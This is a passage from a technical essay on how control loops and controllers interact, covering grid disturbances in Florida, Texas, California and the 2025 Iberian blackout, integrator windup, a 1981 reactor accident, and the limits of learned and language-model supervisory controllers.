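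In 2006, Thornhill and Horch still considered detecting controller interactions from routine data an open problem. A learned correction whose only fault is too much gain would cause oscillation through such an interaction. This type of oscillation is harder to trace because there would be no sticking valve or faulty meter to find, and each controller would pass when tested alone.

Repairing one loop can also affect others. *Dynamic Canonical Correlation Analysis for the Extraction and Diagnosis of Plant-Wide Oscillations* describes a plant where, after engineers repaired one valve, a faster oscillation linked to another, unrepaired valve also weakened. Coupling through feedback and cascades is one possible explanation. A loop with a healthy valve can oscillate too, as Matsuo, Tadakuma and Thornhill point out in *Diagnosis of a Unit-Wide Disturbance Caused by Saturation in a Manipulated Variable*.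 They traced an oscillation throughout a distillation column at Mitsui Chemicals to a pressure loop.

### The Eastern Interconnection on 11 January 2019

On 11 January 2019, one steam turbine in Florida caused oscillations across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised power grid that covers most of eastern North America. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, reconstructs the event in *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019).

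The turbine had a control that compared the steam power going in with the electrical power coming out. If electrical output suddenly falls, the steam can drive the turbine too fast, so the control closed a set of steam valves, the intercept valves, whenever the gap exceeded 20 per cent. A loose connection in a voltage transformer made the calculated electrical output much lower than the real output, so the control closed the valves when there was no real imbalance. Real output then dropped sharply, and the apparent gap disappeared because both figures approached zero. After a fixed time the control reopened the valves, output recovered, the false gap returned, and the cycle repeated.

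The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to peak, about once every four seconds (0.25 Hz). Power swings of about 50 MW appeared as far away as New England. This was a forced oscillation, driven by one device, but the grid also has a natural swing at 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, which is strong in Florida. NERC lists three conditions for strong resonance: matching frequencies, a sensitive location and poor damping of the natural swing. The event met the first two. The natural swing was well damped, with a damping ratio of 12.9 per cent when NERC measured it after the turbine had stopped, and this limited the amplification. Even so, the voltage swing at one 230 kV substation grew from about 4 to 8 kV while the power swing at the turbine stayed constant, and NERC could not explain why.

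The oscillation lasted 18 minutes. The plant required two of its three power signals to agree, but all three used the same voltage transformer, so all three were wrong at the same time. Operators could see the valves opening and closing but did not see the alarm that would have identified the responsible control. They could not regain control of the unit, and the superintendent tripped the turbine by hand. Grid operators elsewhere did not help end the oscillation. Their shared hotline was out of order, some took generators off automatic control to no effect, and they confirmed the source only several hours later. It is difficult to tell in real time whether an oscillation is forced or natural, and the same question arose about the oscillations before the 2025 Iberian blackout.

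NERC advised turbine owners to avoid reset timers between 1.25 and 10 seconds, because these can match the grid's natural oscillations. It also recommended that a control with such a timer trip the unit after a short time instead of cycling indefinitely. No learned controller was involved, but the timing advice would apply to one. A policy that updates every two seconds and alternates between high and low output produces a four-second cycle, which is within that range, even if each action is well within limits.

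After the turbine in Florida tripped, a distant generating unit kept oscillating for about ten seconds. NERC attributed this to poor tuning of that unit's voltage regulator, a problem the disturbance exposed even though nobody was investigating that regulator.

### Plant controllers that held back inverters

In a large solar plant, each inverter, which turns direct current from the panels into alternating current, has its own very fast controller. A plant-level controller sends setpoints to all the inverters so that the plant delivers the required power and voltage. A short circuit on the grid lowers the voltage for a few hundredths of a second, and some inverters briefly stop supplying current. NERC recommends that they return to their previous output within about a second.

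On 7 July 2020, two faults near Los Angeles disturbed solar plants across southern California, and the second cut their output by about 1,000 MW. NERC's *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020) describes one plant whose inverters were set to recover at 10 per cent a second. Recovery should have taken about ten seconds, but it took two and a half to three minutes. NERC considers poor coordination between the plant controller and the inverters a possible cause. At another plant, output took more than 20 seconds to return and rose at two distinct rates, so the investigators again suspected the two layers of control. They could not investigate much further because none of the plants had recorded its electrical behaviour during the fault.

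The evidence from Texas a year later is stronger. A fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa on 9 May 2021 led solar plants to reduce their output by 1,112 MW. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) attributes 153 MW of this to a plant whose inverters were ready to recover quickly but whose plant-level controller limited how fast their output could rise. The limit was meant to help the grid operator balance supply and demand in normal operation, but after the fault it delayed the return of needed power.

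At another plant, the inverters followed an outdated setpoint after a fault. When the voltage returned, they waited a tenth of a second and then followed the plant controller's last instruction, which was to supply reactive power, the component of alternating current that supports voltage. That instruction suited conditions before the fault, but the voltage was now high, and the extra reactive power raised it further until protection relays disconnected every feeder in the plant. NERC and the inverter manufacturer believe that poor coordination between the control layers caused the failure.

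A third problem appeared about six minutes after the fault, when grid frequency briefly reached 60.028 Hz. Plants in Texas must reduce output slightly once frequency passes 60.017 Hz. At 60.028 Hz, a 100 MW plant should have cut its output by about 0.37 MW, but several plants cut far more. One did so because its ramping and frequency controls interacted. Swings of that size make it harder for the grid operator to hold the frequency steady.

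NERC concluded that the two layers were "not properly tuned with each other". Inverters respond far faster than a plant controller, so the plants had the separation of speeds that cascade control requires. Problems arose when a fault put the inverters into a state that the plant controller's limits and setpoints did not allow for. A learned controller that replaced the plant controller would have the same problem. If its training data came from normal operation, the data would include few examples of the second after a fault, and the controller's last setpoint might be the wrong one to resume.

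Published advice did not solve the problem quickly. According to ReliabilityFirst (2020), a regional body that works with NERC, an alert in May 2018 had already asked solar plants to ensure that plant-level ramp limits did not hold back inverter recovery. NERC's *2021 California Solar PV Disturbances Report* describes such interactions as persisting although solutions exist. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* recounts a nearly identical event at Odessa in June 2022. TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance* lists 146 MW lost to plant controller interactions in that event.

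### What a learned policy adds

A learned policy's slope, which is how much its action changes for a small change in the measurement, corresponds to the gain of a PID controller. The slope varies between states, so the policy has no single gain margin. The policy may respond gently in every state that engineers tested but steeply in a narrow band between them, where the loop may become unstable. A controller that keeps learning in service can also change its slope after testing.

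An abrupt policy has an unlimited slope where it switches. Suppose that, on the process with the ten-minute delay, a policy raises the valve signal by 0.1 a minute whenever the measurement is below the setpoint and lowers it by 0.1 a minute whenever the measurement is above. When the signal reaches the correct value, the measurement does not reflect this for another ten minutes, so the signal overshoots by 1 unit before the policy reverses. The same happens on the way down. The signal therefore keeps swinging 1 unit either side of the correct value, with a period of 40 minutes. Moving the signal more slowly makes the swing smaller but does not end it or change its period.

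Bloor and colleagues measured the effect of a gain that no longer suited the process. They trained a network to set PID gains for product concentrations between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³, then gave it a target of 0.88. Near that value, more heat starts to destroy the product instead of making more of it, so the controller has to lower its gain sharply and perhaps reverse its sign. The network kept the gain high and positive, and the loop became unstable. An ordinary PID controller with fixed gains also became unstable and scored worse, at −6.81 against the network's −4.04. After training that included this region, the network reduced the gain and scored −2.07. Learned gains were no more fragile than fixed ones in this test. But an engineer could have predicted the fixed controller's failure from its gain and a curve of concentration against temperature. To predict the network's failure, the engineer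 would also have needed to know what gain it would choose outside its training range.

Rosenthal's experiment isolates the effect of a learned supervisor on the layers below it. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose purity setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes and an MPC layer carried them out, while the baseline used the same kind of MPC with fixed setpoints. When the column started away from its target under unusual feed conditions, adding the language model reduced the 95th-percentile accumulated error across runs from 162 to 59. When the column started on target and the feed then changed, adding it increased the error about tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.90. Another language model, Nemotron-3-Super, roughly doubled the error on this second task.

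Some of the worst runs drifted without oscillating. After a disturbance moved the product off specification, the language model adopted the new purity as its target. A setpoint that follows the measurement leaves the loop beneath it with no error to correct, however well that loop is tuned, so the lower layer stopped correcting the purity. At one operating point this happened in six of ten runs, and in one of them the light component in the bottom product, which should have been 1 per cent, rose towards 69 per cent. Adding one line to the prompt prevented this in all ten repeat runs.

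### Smoothing and its cost

Chatter is rapid switching between actions from one control step to the next. It wears out valves and keeps the inner loops from settling. The policy from Gu and colleagues that never settled is an extreme case. Often the reward does not penalise chatter. Bloor and colleagues penalised the size of each action but not the change from the previous one, so alternating between +1 and −1 incurred the same penalty as staying at +1.

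The simplest remedy is a filter that averages the policy's output over time. If a policy recalculates every minute and alternates between a high and a low value, a filter with a five-minute time constant reduces the alternation to a tenth of its size. But the filter also delays the useful part of the signal, which reduces the stability margin. In the ten-minute-delay example, a controller with a gain of 0.10 could have its gain raised by a factor of 1.57 before going unstable, but only by a factor of 1.22 with the filter. Unlike the chatter, this loss of margin isn't visible on a trend display. If the training simulator did not include the filter, the policy has also learned to control a process that responds faster than the real one.

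A rate limiter restricts how far the output may move in each step. Rosenthal put one between the language model and the MPC layer, so the tenfold loss in disturbance rejection occurred with rate-limited setpoints. A limiter has no effect during small changes. In a large disturbance, the controller commands faster moves than the limiter permits, so the output lags the command, and the lag grows with the size of the swing. A commissioning test with small steps will therefore miss the problem. The ramp limit at Odessa similarly caused harm only after a fault.

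Bloor and colleagues prevented the valve jump described earlier by using the velocity form of PID with their learned gain tuner. This form calculates the change in the valve signal instead of its total value. It does not protect the loop from a gain that is too high, and the instability at 0.88 mol/m³ occurred while it was in use.

Designers can also penalise movement in the objective, as MPC does with its weight R. Rosenthal tried penalties from 1 to 1,000 times the original value in the MPC layer, and none was best everywhere. The setting that worked best at the normal operating point failed badly away from it. A penalty 100 times as heavy gave the best acceptable results elsewhere but still failed at low feed rates, where the two purities become very hard to control independently. An engineer can change the penalty in MPC and run the controller again the same day, whereas changing it in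 a reinforcement learning policy means retraining.

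## Controllers with conflicting aims: the Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply in about 90 seconds. Much of the equipment operated according to its rules. Operators damped two oscillations, solar and wind plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, and an automatic scheme disconnected customers to support the frequency. Each of these actions raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the grid to collapse. The investigators describe no learned controller in the sequence of events.

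A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. The panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), names no single root cause and describes the event as an overvoltage-driven blackout, the first of its kind in Europe. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to an unexpected interaction between oscillations and voltage stability, made worse by inadequate voltage control.

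### Reactive power and voltage

In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors take in energy and return it twice each cycle. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is the size of this back-and-forth flow. It does no useful work, but it strongly affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce reactive power, which raises it. Sending reactive power a long way requires a large voltage difference between the two ends, so a grid has to balance it locally.

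Lightly loaded transmission lines raise the voltage because they produce more reactive power than they absorb. A line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and its inductance absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. For example, a 400 kV line about 100 km long that produces 60 Mvar and has a reactance of 30 ohms absorbs 3 × 30 × 1,000² = 90 Mvar at 1,000 amperes, a net absorption of 30 Mvar. At 500 amperes it absorbs only 22.5 Mvar, so it adds 37.5 Mvar to the grid.

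Large conventional generators can adjust their reactive power continuously through automatic regulators. Bialek reports that only ten conventional plants were providing this service in Spain that day, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind capacity was. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect and disconnect them by hand. Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active output, regardless of the voltage.

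### Two oscillations and the response

From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage, power and frequency in Iberia swung at 0.63 Hz, about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel classed this as a forced oscillation driven by a power-electronic converter. Bialek attributes it to the controls of a single renewable plant, unnamed in the official reports.

A second oscillation, at 0.21 Hz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It was a well-known natural swing in which generators in Iberia move against generators in eastern Europe. Many large generators have stabilisers that damp such swings, but some large Spanish units had none, and the stabilisers in service did not damp this one enough.

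The Spanish and French operators responded under a shared protocol.

| Measure | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | Tie the regions together more strongly | Rose: the lines produced reactive power and took load off their neighbours |
| Cut exports to France by reducing southern generation | Reduce the power flow that feeds the swing | Rose: lighter flows meant less absorption in the lines |
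| Disconnect shunt reactors | Correct low voltage during the swings and improve damping | Rose: the reactors stopped absorbing |
| Set the direct-current link to France to constant power | Stop the link from imitating an ordinary line | No direct effect |

The last measure had a different cost. The link went on exporting power after Spain had begun to lose generation.

According to ENTSO-E, the measures damped the oscillations and the voltage stayed within its permitted range. The rise in voltage was also a foreseeable side effect, since reconnecting a line increases both damping and reactive power production. But Bialek warns that the remedies for a natural oscillation may not work on one driven by inverter controls. The forced oscillation in Florida in 2019 ended only when somebody tripped the turbine causing it.

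*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US power research institute EPRI, reports that operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions over the morning. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setpoint of the direct-current link. The software that checks a grid for dangerous conditions typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so a burst of switching can leave operators with an out-of-date assessment.

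### From high voltage to collapse

By 12:32 the oscillations had died away and voltages on the 400 kV network were below 420 kV. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since revised to use the panel's final report, lists what was holding the voltage down in southern Spain. Renewable plants at fixed power factor were absorbing 2,300 Mvar, the connected reactors 1,300 Mvar and the conventional generators 74 Mvar. More than 60 per cent of this absorption therefore came from plants that would absorb less as soon as their output fell.

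Their output then fell. Large renewable plants reduced it by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. For a plant at fixed power factor pf,

Q = P · tan(arccos pf)

where P is active and Q reactive power. At a power factor of 0.98 this gives 0.203 Mvar for each megawatt, so the reduction removed about 100 Mvar of absorption while the voltage was already climbing.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | 500 MW |
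| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand from local distribution grids rises | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins | |
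| 12:33:20 | The connection to Morocco trips | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips | |

In the Granada trip, a plant disconnected even though the transmission grid was within its voltage limits. The 400 kV side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, below the Spanish maximum of 435 kV. But the relay that tripped the plant measured the 220 kV side, where a fixed transformer ratio made the voltage higher relative to its nominal value. It tripped without delay at 1.10 times nominal, or 242 kV, which was below that network's upper limit of 245 kV. The trip disconnected 355 MW of generation and removed 165 Mvar of reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage for every other plant nearby.

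Each later trip did the same. Losing generation also reduced the flows on the lines, which then absorbed less reactive power. Transmission voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time plants supplying about 2,000 MW had tripped. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, notes that some plants had protection thresholds below the required limits, and that some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because the rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

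As the system lost generation, the frequency fell and automatic load shedding began disconnecting customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The panel found that the shedding worked as designed. But it also pushed the voltage up again, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and lines carry less current when demand falls. Bialek adds that blocking the shedding would not have saved the system. Spain needed up to 16 hours to restore supply and Portugal 12.

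### Findings, gaps and disputes

The panel's final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, calls ineffective voltage control in Spain the "key phenomenon" and finds that much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Early public debate had blamed a lack of inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating generators provide. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. In the last 38 seconds, manual control was too slow, and only automatic devices could have limited the voltage rise.

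The panel also does not know why the 208 MW of smaller units reduced output or disconnected, and it could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928 MW group. Near Granada, voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but Albustami and Taha point out that the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of this rise. The size of the effects is not well understood, although their direction is.

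Sources also disagree about the cause of the first oscillation. Reversemode (2025), a security researcher's blog, quotes a statement that it attributes to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica. According to the statement, poor control of a large solar plant in Badajoz province caused the oscillation, and the plant's staff had described an earlier, similar failure as the result of an experiment in running the plant. EPRI's location software also placed the likely source nearest to Mérida, in the same province. But EPRI, which worked from the panel's earlier factual report, was not certain that the oscillations were forced. It found a second harmonic in both the 12:03 and the 12:19 oscillations, which can indicate a forced oscillation, although the panel treats the later one as natural.

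EPRI estimated damping ratios of 1 per cent or less during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the operators' measures were relatively ineffective. That inference is weak if the first oscillation was forced, because a device that keeps driving an oscillation also keeps its amplitude steady. The estimated damping is then near zero even in a well-damped grid.

Responsibility is harder to settle, partly because the main parties have interests in the answer. Red Eléctrica (2025) blames generators for not providing the dynamic voltage control required of them. Industry associations replied, in a statement in Strategic Energy (2025), that the law did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage. The two claims mostly concern different plants, and the panel's findings support both. Several conventional generators missed their reactive power targets too often, without financial penalty,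 and renewable plants followed a rule that prevented them from controlling voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large generating companies, paid for the EPRI review, which emphasizes the operator's switching and how few voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day, the fewest of 2025.

The panel did not assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened a probe into Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five probes into each of the big generating companies over alleged serious breaches. As of August 2026, Bialek knew of no results.

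Spain changed its rule on fixed power factor on 12 June 2025, when it updated Operational Procedure 7.4 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. Red Eléctrica began authorising plants to do so in October 2025, and further rules followed by 2026. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, also include automatic switching of shunt reactors, slower changes in plant output and a normal voltage ceiling of 420 kV. In France, about half of the reactors can already connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

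### How far the analogy holds

A controller can meet its own objective while harming a quantity that the objective leaves out. A plant at fixed power factor met its target during the 500 MW reduction by absorbing less reactive power as its output fell. The damping protocol and the load shedding had similar side effects. The operators also could not see the whole problem in time. According to pv magazine, they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

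Albustami and Taha tested which conditions are necessary for such a cascade. They built a simulated 2,000-node grid, adjusted it to resemble Iberia before the collapse, and reduced the output of its renewable plants by 708 MW over 48 seconds. The first plant tripped after 15.2 seconds, and the area separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds later. When the plants instead adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them tripped and the area stayed connected. When plants tripped but the simulation preserved their reactive absorption, the area separated 40 seconds after the first trip instead of four.

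This is good evidence that the fixed-ratio rule mattered, though it comes from a model with a stronger connection to its neighbours than Iberia has. Even with a better objective, the plants had little margin in the successful run, where voltages at the relays peaked just under 1.099 times nominal, against a trip level of 1.10.

Other parts of the blackout fit the analogy badly. According to the panel, a malfunction caused the first oscillation. Some relays were set below the required limits, and some generators missed their reactive power targets. These were failures to follow rules, so better-matched objectives would not have prevented them. The damping measures were human decisions with a known side effect. Red Eléctrica was responsible for voltage and had generators and reactors to control it, but these were too few, too slow or in the wrong places. The Iberian case is at least as much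 an example of weak voltage control as of conflicting aims.

The link to learned control is more direct in simulations of distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to customers, where researchers often reward a policy for reducing losses. A load that needs a fixed amount of power draws less current at a higher voltage, and losses in the wires vary with the square of the current. Raising the voltage by 5 per cent therefore cuts these losses by about 9 per cent, so a reward based only on losses favours higher voltage.

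*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks for reinforcement learning, scores network losses and voltage violations separately. In one task, six controllers adjust flexible demand. Their reward is the negative of the total network loss, while a separate measure counts the points in the network whose voltage is outside the safe band. The benchmark reports this count as a separate rate, so low losses cannot conceal poor voltage control. Similarly, the objective in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) covers losses, capacitor switching and battery use, while a separate safety term penalizes voltage violations, with a weight that the method adjusts during training.

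Both studies try to manage the conflict between losses and voltage. A designer who knows about the neglected quantity can add a penalty for it, which no one had done for the fixed-power-factor plants in Spain. The form of the penalty still matters. A count of violations is the same whether the voltage is in the middle of the band or just inside its edge, so it doesn't reward the policy for keeping a margin. With the limit at 435 kV, such a count for the Spanish transmission grid would have stayed at zero until 12:33:18.

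Learned controllers that each behave acceptably alone can also break a limit together, even when they share the same aim. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) separately trained agents to regulate voltage by controlling energy storage in different parts of a network. Because the agents' combined actions could be excessive and cause voltage violations, the researchers added a step that coordinates and corrects the actions while the agents run.

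A designer can also train a policy in a simulation of the whole network, so that training includes the side effects of the policy's actions. The result is only as good as the simulator. The panel's static models reproduced a 16 kV rise near Granada as 4 kV. Training on a model with that error would make a fast cut in output look much safer than it is, even if the reward included voltage.

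## Saturation, overrides and trips that cut the chain of command

A valve at its limit, an override or a trip can leave the upper layer sending setpoints that change nothing. Conventional controllers handle this with the return signal described earlier, which reports what the plant actually received. A learned controller often lacks that signal, and may have no obvious way to use it even when it is available.

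### Integrator windup

Integrator windup occurs when a controller's integral term keeps growing while changes in its output have no effect. For example, a temperature loop heats a column by opening a steam valve, with a gain K of 2, an integral time Ti of 10 minutes and no windup protection. Temperature and valve opening are both expressed as percentages of their full range. When the steam pressure drops, the valve opens to 100 per cent, but the column stays 5 per cent too cold (the error, e) for another 40 minutes. The integral term grows by K × e / Ti = 2 × 5 / 10 = 1 per cent a minute, so the computed output climbs to 140 per cent while the valve stays at 100.

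Suppose, for simplicity, that the steam pressure then recovers and the column immediately becomes 5 per cent too hot. The proportional term swings from +10 to −10 per cent, lowering the computed output to 120 per cent. The integral term now shrinks by 1 per cent a minute, so the valve stays fully open and keeps heating the column for another 20 minutes.

| Time since the valve reached 100% | Error | Computed output | Valve opening |
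|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | +5% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 minutes, before the reversal | +5% | 140% | 100% |
| 40 minutes, after the reversal | −5% | 120% | 100% |
| 60 minutes | −5% | 100% | 100%, about to close |
| 70 minutes | −5% | 90% | 90% |

If the error has size e₁ during a saturation of length T, and size e₂ in the other direction afterwards, the valve stays open for an extra

T·(e₁/e₂) − Ti·(1 + e₁/e₂)

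The gain cancels out, so lowering K does not shorten the delay. A smaller error after the reversal makes the delay longer. With an error of −1 per cent instead of −5, the valve would stay open for 140 minutes, unless the column overheated enough to unwind the controller sooner.

A saturated valve can contribute to a serious accident, as a naphtha valve did at the Toledo refinery in Ohio in 2022, but windup can also occur when a valve is not at its limit. When the low selector on the distillation column holds the steam valve at 55 per cent for the pressure controller, the temperature controller still integrates its error. Its output climbs as it would with a stuck valve, although the steam valve looks normal on the operator's screen. When the pressure falls, the selector cannot return the valve to the temperature controller until the accumulated excess has gone.

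### Anti-windup, external reset feedback and bumpless transfer

The simplest anti-windup rule stops the integral term whenever the output is at a limit and the error would push it further. With this rule, the computed output in the example stays at 100 per cent for all 40 minutes. At the reversal it drops to 80 per cent, and the valve starts to close immediately.

External reset feedback goes further by building the integral term from the signal that reached the process:

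u = K·e + F

Ti · dF/dt = u_applied − F

F is the controller's stored term, including its bias. When the plant applies the computed output, u_applied equals u and the second line reduces to dF/dt = K·e/Ti, which is ordinary integral action. When the valve sticks at 100 per cent, F settles at 100 and the computed output at 110, however long the saturation lasts. The reversal then brings the output to about 90.

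The same arrangement works for overrides if every controller at the selector receives the selected output. With the valve at 55 per cent, the temperature controller's output settles at 55 + K·e. This stays above 55 while the column is too cold and falls below 55 as soon as the temperature passes its setpoint, which is when the low selector should return control of the valve to the temperature controller. In a cascade, the outer controller can use the inner loop's measured flow as u_applied, so its integral term does not wind up when the inner loop is slow or blocked.

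Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in output when command passes from one controller to another, or from an operator to a controller. Suppose an operator has set the valve by hand to 62 per cent while the controller's output is 40 per cent. Switching to automatic would immediately move the valve by 22 percentage points. The control system therefore sets F so that the first automatic output equals the present valve position. With an error of 3 per cent and a gain of 2, F = 62 − 2 × 3 = 56. Integral action then removes the error gradually.

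### Why this is harder for a learned policy

A PID controller stores its accumulated error in one number, the integral term, which an engineer can clamp or overwrite. A policy that acts only on present measurements stores no history, so it cannot wind up, but it may command a loop that has wound up.

Suppose a learned supervisor sends the temperature setpoint to the unprotected loop above. The valve was saturated for 40 minutes before the reversal on Monday and for 21 on Tuesday. On both days, the supervisor receives readings that the column is 5 per cent too hot and the valve is 100 per cent open. But the loop's computed output is 120 per cent on Monday and 101 per cent on Tuesday. Lowering the setpoint by 1 per cent lowers that output by 2 percentage points. To start closing the valve at once, the supervisor must therefore cut the setpoint by more than 10 per cent on Monday and by just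 over 0.5 per cent on Tuesday.

A policy that receives only these readings must take the same action on both days. If its training penalises the squared distance from the right cut, and both situations are equally common, it learns the average, 5.25 per cent. That cut leaves the valve fully open on Monday and drops it abruptly to 90.5 per cent on Tuesday. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state (the Markov property). The two readings lack this property because they omit the integral term.

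An active override is hidden in the same way. A reflux flow of 18 tonnes an hour against a setpoint of 20 can have several causes:

- The reflux valve is fully open. A higher setpoint achieves nothing and may wind up the loop.
- A selector has given the valve to a controller that keeps the reflux drum from running dry. The useful move is to draw less product from the drum.
- An operator has put the loop in manual. The supervisor should wait.
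- The flow meter is wrong. The supervisor should not act on the reading at all.

A record of past readings can help a policy distinguish these cases. The residual controller by Abbas and colleagues, for example, receives a short history of the legacy controller's outputs. But if the record stores the output after the limit, every entry during saturation is 100, and a short record looks the same after 21 minutes as after 40. A single value of the computed output before the limit would distinguish the two days.

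Giving a policy memory brings back the risk of windup. Designers who want a policy to remove lasting errors may give it the accumulated error as an input, and that sum grows during saturation just as an integral term does. A recurrent network, which passes internal values from each step to the next, can learn to accumulate errors even if nobody designed it to. If its training never included a saturated valve, training gave it no reason to stop accumulating during saturation. An engineer cannot simply clamp the network's accumulated error, because it may be spread over many internal values that also serve other purposes.

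Even a policy without memory can wind up, because the control system keeps the last setpoint the policy wrote and each increase adds to it. Suppose the reflux setpoint starts at 20 tonnes an hour and the policy raises it by 0.5 every minute while the flow is too low. After 40 minutes of saturation the setpoint is 40, and when the supply recovers, the flow loop drives the flow toward it. Adding each increase to the measured flow, rather than to the last setpoint, prevents the build-up.

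Bumpless transfer also needs a substitute, because the policy has no integral term to reset. If the valve is at 62 per cent and the policy's first action is 40 per cent, a designer can add an offset of 22 percentage points and let it fade over several minutes. Until it fades, the plant receives commands that differ from the policy's output, and a policy trained without such offsets is operating outside its training conditions.

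These difficulties follow from the arithmetic of the loop, but that arithmetic does not determine how much they degrade a trained policy's performance in practice. A direct test would be to train the same policy twice on a simulated column with a saturating valve, once with the loop's computed output among its inputs and once without, and compare the overshoot after long saturations.

MPC can also send setpoints to a blocked loop, but commercial packages commonly read the status of each loop beneath them and treat a saturated valve as a constraint in the next calculation. An engineer can add that constraint to an MPC already in service, whereas a learned policy must have been trained on the situation or rely on extra logic around it.

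### A reactor whose computer froze its outputs

The lower layer can also stop following commands because it has been instructed to. In *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, an October 1981 newsletter hosted online by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, describes such an accident at another company. A computer controlling a batch reactor was programmed to respond to every fault by leaving all the controlled variables as they were and sounding an alarm. The accident did not involve a learned controller.

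Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water to the reflux condenser, when it received a signal that the oil level in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze its outputs, which kept the cooling water flow low. The operators investigated the gearbox and found that the signal was false. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

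Apart from the false signal, nothing malfunctioned. Holding every output is sensible when a process is steady, because the present flows are roughly right, but just after a catalyst addition the process needs more cooling than the present flow provides. The company had carried out a hazard study of the plant, but the people involved treated the computer as a black box. Kletz recommended working out what the computer would do for every possible deviation, and considering each fault separately for each stage of operation.

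The alarm also drew attention to the supposed cause, low oil, when the urgent problem was that the cooling had stopped responding. A learned supervisor above the same logic would have had a similar problem. Without a signal that the outputs were frozen, it would have received readings of a rising temperature and a cooling flow that did not follow its setpoint. If it had kept raising that setpoint, the whole increase would have reached the valve at once when an operator released the hold.

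In 1981, some companies used computers only as supervisory controllers because they feared hidden software errors. Companies that let a learned controller write only setpoints make much the same choice today. This limits the damage a bad command can do, but it doesn't prevent fixed logic from ignoring the controller's good commands.

### Data centres that left the grid at the third dip

The power grid offers a larger example of fixed logic working as written. NERC's *Incident Review* describes the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand from the Eastern Interconnection at around 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. All of it was data-centre load, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. The review mentions no learned controller at either the data centres or the utilities.

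The event began when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so circuit breakers open and then automatically close again to test whether the line is sound. The breakers on this line were set to try three times, closing both ends together the first time and each end separately after that. Because the fault was permanent, each closure made the voltage dip again, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. There were six dips in 82 seconds, and the protection cleared the fault correctly each time.

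Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over the load during a voltage dip. Battery systems typically return it to the grid once the voltage recovers, while systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine usually need someone to switch it back by hand. Some sites also count dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it. Bauer (2025), in slides for NERC, calls this philosophy "3 strikes you're out".

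| Dip | Time after the first fault | Duration | Dips in the past 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. The number stored in the counters had changed since the second dip, and that number is hidden state of the same kind as an integral term. The third dip's length does not explain the response, because it was shorter than the second.

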